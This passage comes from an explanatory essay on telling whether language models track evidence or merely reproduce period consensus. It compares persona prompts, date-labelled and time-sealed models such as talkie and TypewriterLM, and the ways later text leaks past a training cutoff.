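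If a chronicle listed what most physicians believed about every medical question in every year, a program that looked up its answers there would get a perfect score on any benchmark of past medical opinion, even though it could not weigh evidence. A truth-tracker that knew the history of medicine would get the same score, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the persona's answers.

A model that tracks the truth can still score poorly. A chemist can know that phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released, does not exist, but not know when chemists stopped believing in it. Likewise, a model could follow the evidence about cholera perfectly and be wrong by decades about when doctors changed their minds.

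The wording of the year-by-year questions adds to the problem. Each question names the guideline in force at a past date but then asks whether the model agrees with the statement. A model that took this as a request for its own view would accept the better-supported recommendation whatever the year. Where the update followed new evidence, a model that tracks the truth could therefore accept only the new statement for every year, which Guan and colleagues count as an error.

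### Checking knowledge before a persona experiment

Tests of dated knowledge help prepare a persona experiment. If a model playing a physician of 1840 rejects a belief that was common at the time, it may have slipped out of the role, or it may never have learned that physicians held that belief. A tester can find out which by first asking the model, without assigning it a role, what most physicians of 1840 believed.

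Suppose a tester has a list of 100 past beliefs, and the model, asked directly, reports 70 of them correctly. When asked to answer as a past expert, it gives the period answer for 63 of those 70 and for none of the others. The role seems to fail 37% of the time when scored on all 100 beliefs, but it succeeds 90% of the time on the beliefs the model knows. Scoring only the beliefs the model knows is safer than the selection by von Klinski and colleagues, which discards cases in which the model's default answer differs from present consensus.

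When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside genuine period answers, the models chose the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. A model may therefore recognise a past belief in a multiple-choice test without being able to state it unaided, so testers should ask open questions.

The answer key should come from the period itself, because one based on later histories could repeat the false impression that opinion about childbed fever was unanimous. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, points out that benchmarks based on Wikipedia give a retrospective view, while those based on old newspapers preserve what people wrote at the time. One newspaper benchmark has about 485,000 questions drawn from American newspapers of 1800 to 1920.

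A high overall score on an existing benchmark is no substitute for checking each belief. The best models now score above 95 on the knowledge and inference questions in *Chronologic*. But only about a third of the benchmark's questions cover the years before 1881, and few of those are likely to concern what physicians believed about disease in 1840.

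## Does building the date into training solve the problem?

With a cutoff prompt, a user asks a model to disregard text it was trained on. Developers can also build the date into training. A *date-conditioned model* is trained on text from many periods, labeled by date, so that a user can later specify a date. A *time-sealed model*, also called a vintage or historical language model, is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Suppose a tester wants to know what the evidence of 1855 supported. A date-conditioned model would still have been trained on the microbiology of the 1880s, while a model sealed at the end of 1855 would not.

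### Supplying the date with the text

The simplest design is to label each training text with its date. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version from 2022, in which Dhingra and colleagues put a timestamp before each passage while pre-training a model called T5. The model could then write text to suit a given date, and developers could update it quickly with newly dated text. Owain Evans proposes something similar in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Developers would train a model on everything up to the present, with a clear date on every document, and users would prompt it for the date they want. Evans accepts that later knowledge might contaminate such a model, so it would not be a true vintage model.

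Contamination from other years is possible because the model processes every passage with the same weights. Training on a textbook from 1890 adjusts the weights that the model later uses to answer for 1840, and the date is only one more piece of input. If people in 1840 often wrote about a question, training pushes the model towards the period's answer, since a model that predicts mentions of bacteria in text labelled 1840 will often be wrong. When hardly anyone wrote about a question, there is little text to correct the model, and it may fill the gap with what it learned from other years.

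Later knowledge can help a model predict earlier text. Suppose the training text for 1854 includes a table of cholera deaths among the customers of different water companies. A model that has learned from later books that cholera spreads through water will predict the figures better than one that has learned only what most physicians thought in 1854. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it would reward using the later discovery even though the table is correctly labeled 1854.

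A date-conditioned model may still recover past consensus well, perhaps better than a persona prompt does, because it was trained to match text to dates. But a truth-tracker and a belief simulator could both learn to do this. If the model gives an answer ahead of its time, the tester still can't tell whether it came from evidence available at that date or from later text.

### Designs that share less between periods

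Some developers keep one large base model and train a small extra component, called an adapter, for each period. Faro and colleagues warn that the base model may still hold knowledge from every period. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues studied how word meanings change over time. They found that models trained from scratch on each period's text kept the periods apart better than a modern model with further training on old text.

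TiMoE, the system that Faro and colleagues built, consists of six separate models, called experts. Each has 480 million parameters and learned from web pages collected in one two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, the system switches off the experts from later periods and combines the predictions of the others:

P(next token) = Σ wₖ × Pₖ(next token)

Here Pₖ is the probability that expert *k* gives to a possible next token, and wₖ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1. In some versions, a small network called the router sets the weights according to the text. The router is trained on text from all periods, so in principle it could carry some later information, but it can only set the weights of the permitted experts. A question about 2013 has only one permitted expert, so the router has no influence.

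Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers changed over time. The better versions were about three percentage points more accurate than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters. But on eight general tests, the best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all the text together. Separating the periods lowers general performance because each expert is trained on only a fraction of the text, even though much of what a model needs to learn, such as grammar and arithmetic, is the same in every period.

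Sharing forwards in time is harmless, because a model of 1890 may use anything learned from the text of 1840. Evans therefore suggests training one model in chronological order and copying it at the chosen date. The developers then either stop training the copy or train it further on the older text, while the original continues to later years.

| Design | What the periods share | How later text could affect an earlier date |
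|---|---|---|
| Date label on each document | All the weights | Directly, through the shared weights |
| Adapter for each period | A modern base model | Through the base model |
| TiMoE | A small router | Only through the weight given to permitted experts |
| Chronological training with a copy | Weights learned before the copy | Only if the older text is contaminated |
| Time-sealed model | Nothing from after the cutoff | Through contaminated text or post-training |

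### A separate model for every year

For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers sorted the pages by the date a web crawler collected them. This is a safe way to enforce a cutoff because a page collected in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain information about events after 2015.

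Post-training needed its own precautions, because existing question-and-answer examples are written by people who know about later events or by models trained on text about them. Yan and colleagues had one modern model, Qwen3-4B, select suitable documents from each year and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn them into questions and answers. The second model could use only words from the source document and a list of grammatical words such as conjunctions and pronouns, and a program discarded any pair that broke this rule. The rule should keep out the names of later people and products, but it is less certain to keep out later opinions, because modern models still chose the documents and which of their claims to ask about.

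The twelve models make it possible to estimate how much later text improves a forecast. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They compared two ratings of each headline. One came from a model whose cutoff was the year before the headline, and the other came from the 2024 model, which had probably read about what happened next. They then fitted this equation, with adjustments for the company and the date:

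return = β₁ × early rating + β₂ × (late rating − early rating) + error

The second term measures what the later model's rating adds. A one-standard-deviation increase in this term was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher. Yan and colleagues call this the lookahead premium.

The figure probably overstates the effect of hindsight. Two models that had never seen the outcomes would still disagree about some headlines, and two imperfect readings of a headline usually predict better than one. The second term could therefore be positive without any hindsight. A simpler comparison gives a smaller difference. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rating was associated with a return of 28.3 basis points for the models with early cutoffs and 33.0 for the 2024 model. Some of that gap may also arise because the 2024 model is slightly better in general. It averaged 41.8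 on a set of standard tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues found in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) that investment portfolios based on their sealed models performed close to those based on models that had seen later data.

A yearly series of models would be very useful for studying overturned beliefs, not just share prices. Where evidence against a belief appears years before experts accept it, a tester could see which year's model first changes its answer. A truth-tracker's answer should change soon after the evidence appears, while a belief simulator's should change when experts accept the evidence. For cholera, the series would need to run from before John Snow's work to the end of the nineteenth century.

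### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Three projects have trained fairly large models on much older text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of models with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913*, was trained on English text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. The figures for Ranke-4B below come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents sealed models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

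| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Examples from old reference books, then feedback and conversations from Claude models |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913 to 1946 | Period texts only, by the team's account |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Answers built from the words of old texts, with modern models helping to write and select examples |

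Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that the Ranke-4B team trained new models because prompting cannot remove an existing model's knowledge of later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. They report that their date-limited models reproduce a period's beliefs and uncertainties more reliably, but their post includes no measurements of this.

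Old text is hard to prepare. Someone has to scan each page and convert the image to text with software, which often makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary software's uncorrected output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it has sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text, which defeats the purpose of sealing.

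### How well the seals hold

Text from after the cutoff can get into the training data under the wrong date, or as a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise documents with anachronistic phrases and removed them, but it missed some. Talkie can still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

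The TypewriterLM researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, yet their model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to periodicals. The library's date for a journal could be the year of its first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes published decades later.

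To measure leakage, they asked several sealed models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 onwards. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The looser standard did not require the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Looser | Events after the cutoff, strict | Looser |
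|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller set of examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The seals look good by this test, but the figures for later events are low partly because the models have poor recall. TypewriterLM met the strict standard for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, even though its training text probably covered them much more fully than later ones. The training text could therefore have included some later events that the model failed to recall. The test also doesn't detect values or opinions from after the cutoff, as the researchers acknowledge.

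A second method measures how surprising a model finds a description of an event. The researchers add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token and divide by the length of the text:

surprise in bits per byte = −Σ ln P(token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

For TypewriterLM and other sealed models, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it remained fairly flat. Talkie showed a similar rise on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, sharpest for the 1950s and 1960s. These results are good evidence that most of the later text is missing, but an average over thousands of events can't show that a particular correction is missing. A tester using talkie on a scientific belief would have to search its training text for the correction to that belief.

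Post-training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to a range of prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers it rated higher. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the feedback stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like those on modern websites, so the judge's influence can be visible.

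The judge's ratings could also influence talkie in a less visible way that would matter more here. Suppose talkie produces two answers about the origin of the continents, one saying that they have moved and one saying that they have not. If the judge rates the first higher because it matches present consensus, training will make talkie more likely to give that answer, even without showing it any modern geology. The judge's task was to rate how well talkie followed instructions, so this may have happened rarely or not at all. A tester could avoid this possible influence by using the version of talkie from before post-training. TypewriterLM is less exposed to it because its answers had to come from old documents.

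### What a sealed model's answer can show

A well-sealed model was not trained on the correction, so a simulator has no later experts to copy. If the model still reaches the later view, that counts in favour of a tracker, provided that the text contains enough evidence and the answer key is independent.

Suppose a belief was dominant before the cutoff and the evidence against it was already in print. As in the earlier calculations, the numbers are only illustrative. Let a tracker have a 0.3 chance of reaching the later truth and a simulator a 0.05 chance. The tracker's chance is well below 1 because the evidence may be hard to interpret, and the simulator's is above 0 because it might copy a dissenter. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the model reaches the later truth, the probability that it is a tracker becomes:

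P(*T* | later truth) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.86

The likelihood ratio is 6, compared with 1 for a persona prompt. If the model repeats the old view instead, the probability falls only to 0.42, because a tracker would do that 70% of the time. The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | Chance that a tracker reaches the truth | Chance that a simulator does | Probability of a tracker if it does | If it repeats the old view |
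|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text and a capable model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| One chance in ten that the correction leaked | 0.36 | 0.135 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Surviving text favours the dissenters | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Weak model | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The second row assumes that either kind of model would give the later answer 90% of the time if the correction had leaked. A small risk of leakage has a large effect because a simulator rarely reaches the truth without a leak. In this example, two-thirds of its correct answers would come from the leak.

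Testing more beliefs helps, as long as the results are independent. With the figures in the first row, a model that reaches the truth on three of ten overturned beliefs would have a 0.96 probability of being a tracker, and one that fails on all ten would have a probability of about 0.05. But if the model is weak, as in the last row, failing on all ten lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.47. So the tester needs to know how capable the model is before drawing conclusions from its failures.

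Which belief to test depends on the model's cutoff. Cholera is no use for testing talkie or TypewriterLM, because by 1913 physicians had accepted that a bacterium causes it. Continental drift would suit talkie better. Alfred Wegener had published evidence for it by 1915, such as matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic, but most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. If talkie's answers favoured drift, the tester would also want to check whether they favoured dissenters of the 1920s who were wrong, such as Albert Abrams, an American physician who claimed to diagnose diseases by electrical measurements on a drop of blood.

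### Are the sealed models capable enough?

Existing results suggest that today's sealed models are closer to the last row of the table than to the first. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. TypewriterLM got 27.9%, Talkie got 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, got 51.6%.

Modern tests are somewhat unfair to these models. The TypewriterLM researchers had a modern model rewrite questions about everyday activities in the style and setting of an earlier century. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed about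 half of the gap on tests of knowledge. Talkie came close to the twin on basic language and number skills.

In the *Chronologic* benchmark, Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's performance depends on how researchers test it. When they measured which of several given answers each model assigned the highest probability, talkie's base version did best of the seven models tested this way. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge and inference, even after post-training, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. A tester could therefore learn more by comparing the probabilities talkie assigns to "the continents have moved" and "the continents have always been where they are" than by asking it for an essay. The two sentences would need similar wording, since style alone may make one more probable.

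There is still little evidence that a sealed model can go beyond its training text. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of programs in Python and asked for new ones. The models solved a small number of problems, all with single-line programs or small changes to an example. One model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This seems to show some understanding of how to reverse an operation, but working out that the continents move is much harder.

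Levine and colleagues hope to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would bear on whether a model can separate truth from consensus only where the discovery went against what experts believed at the time.

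Larger sealed models should be more capable, but the supply of old text limits their useful size. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Evans suggests having a weaker sealed model write variations on the old documents, which would provide more training text without using a modern model. That might help a model absorb the documents better, but it would add no new evidence.

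The evidence itself may also be missing from the training data. Evans points out that engineers in 1800 had a great deal of practical knowledge that few of them wrote down. A scientist's tables may survive only in a poor scan, with the numbers garbled. Before interpreting a failure, a tester could put the evidence in the prompt in neutral form, for instance as a table of deaths from an invented disease among the customers of two invented water companies. If the model can't draw the right conclusion from that table, its answer about cholera is a very weak test of whether it follows evidence or opinion.

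### Surviving archives and past minds

A sealed model learns from the texts that survived, which record a small and uneven part of what people thought. Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such models capture the structure of surviving archives rather than simulate past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which kinds of text people produced and what later generations kept. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, claims about public discussion and claims about whole populations.

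Claims about past views of childbed fever can describe texts, discussion or the population, and each kind needs more support than the one before. A claim about texts might be that medical books before 1840 often mention bad air. A claim about discussion might be that their writers treated contagion as a serious possibility. A claim about the population might be that most physicians rejected contagion. A sealed model gives fairly direct evidence for the claim about texts, but for the claim about the population we would also need to know how physicians who published differed from the many who did not.

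The archives behind the current models are narrow in other ways. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library, with more American than British publications and little from other English-speaking countries. Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. The Hungarian magazine Múlt-kor reports in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical and methodological distortions in talkie. The headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

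A model's opinions can also be older than its cutoff. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), a summary of an essay on talkie, stresses that 1930 is only the latest date in talkie's training text. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its default answer about disease could reflect medicine from well before its 1913 cutoff. If it blamed foul air, it might be repeating the most common view in its training text rather than the view experts held in 1913.

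Poibeau's argument is a strong objection to using a sealed model as a survey of past physicians. It is a weaker objection to the test for truth-tracking, which compares the model's answer with the evidence and opinion in its own training text, because the tester can examine that text directly. For example, the tester could measure the prevailing opinion on continental drift by counting how many of talkie's geological sources accept it, without needing to know what unpublished geologists thought.

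But archives can bring in hindsight even when every document is genuinely old. What people preserve depends on what they later care about, an effect Evans calls a "shadow of the future". Libraries had good reason to keep John Snow's book on cholera after he turned out to be right, and less reason to keep the pamphlets of those who argued against him. Snow's view would then be more common in a belief simulator's training data than in what a physician encountered in 1855, and the simulator could answer "water" by repeating the most common view in that data. In the third row of the earlier table, this effect raises the simulator's chance of a correct answer from 0.05 to 0.15, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 6 to 2 even though no text from after the cutoff has leaked in.

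Newspapers and journals may reduce this bias, since libraries usually kept complete runs, which include the losing side's arguments. A tester could also choose beliefs for which both sides are well represented in the training text.

### Beliefs overturned after a modern model's training

A present-day model also has a training cutoff, and it is much more capable than talkie and was trained on far more text. If experts overturn a belief after the cutoff, the correction isn't in the model's training data, so the test doesn't require training a special model.

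The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent example from computer science. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, every method takes time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed number *c* greater than 0. Researchers assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

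The answer key here comes from a proof, so it doesn't depend on what computer scientists now believe. A tester could take a model whose training ended before October 2026, turn off its web search and ask how likely the hypothesis is to be true. A simulator of computer scientists would give it a high probability. A low probability, backed by a relevant argument, would be some evidence that the model is a tracker.

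The tester would learn much less from a high probability, because the evidence available before October mostly supported the hypothesis. Researchers had looked for a much faster method for decades without finding one, so a careful reasoner seeking the truth in limited time could reasonably have concluded that none existed. But unlike a medical finding, a mathematical proof needs no new observations, so a sufficiently able reasoner could have found this one earlier. The tester might therefore give the model time to look for a proof or a refutation, rather than asking only for its opinion.

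The OpenAI system's proof shows that an AI system can reach a truth that contradicts a widely used assumption, which it could not have done by copying the view of most researchers. But the proof doesn't show that the system's ordinary answers are right when the accepted view is wrong. The system was working on a problem whose solution could be checked step by step. Before finding the proof, it might have answered a casual question by repeating the accepted view.

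A fair test would also need conjectures that mathematicians believed and later proved, because otherwise a model that doubted everything would score well. Brier scores on the proved and disproved conjectures would show whether the model doubted the right claims. The tester would have to check that most experts had believed each conjecture, since a famous one can remain open for a long time without a consensus that it is true.

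*A Language Model from 1913* points out that a model's real cutoff can differ from the one its developers announce, so the real cutoff also needs checking. Asking the model about events in the months before the refutation would help to establish it. Models with freely available weights are especially convenient because researchers can keep a copy that is never trained on the correction. New models will have been trained on it, so they will be no more useful for this test than present models are for a test about cholera.

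The ETH test is a possible experiment. In a related one, researchers tested models on discoveries from after their cutoffs, though not on beliefs that experts had rejected. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

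Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that discoveries come with errors. They consider the candidates that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If γ is the average probability that such a candidate is true, weighted by how often the model proposes it, then:

expected discoveries / expected false proposals = γ / (1 − γ)

The model should produce one false proposal for every discovery when γ is 0.5, and seven for every three discoveries when γ is 0.3. The same trade-off would affect a test on overturned beliefs. A model that disagrees with the experts often enough to be right before them will sometimes be wrong when it disagrees, even if it weighs the evidence well. A few errors would therefore not rule out that the model tracks the truth.
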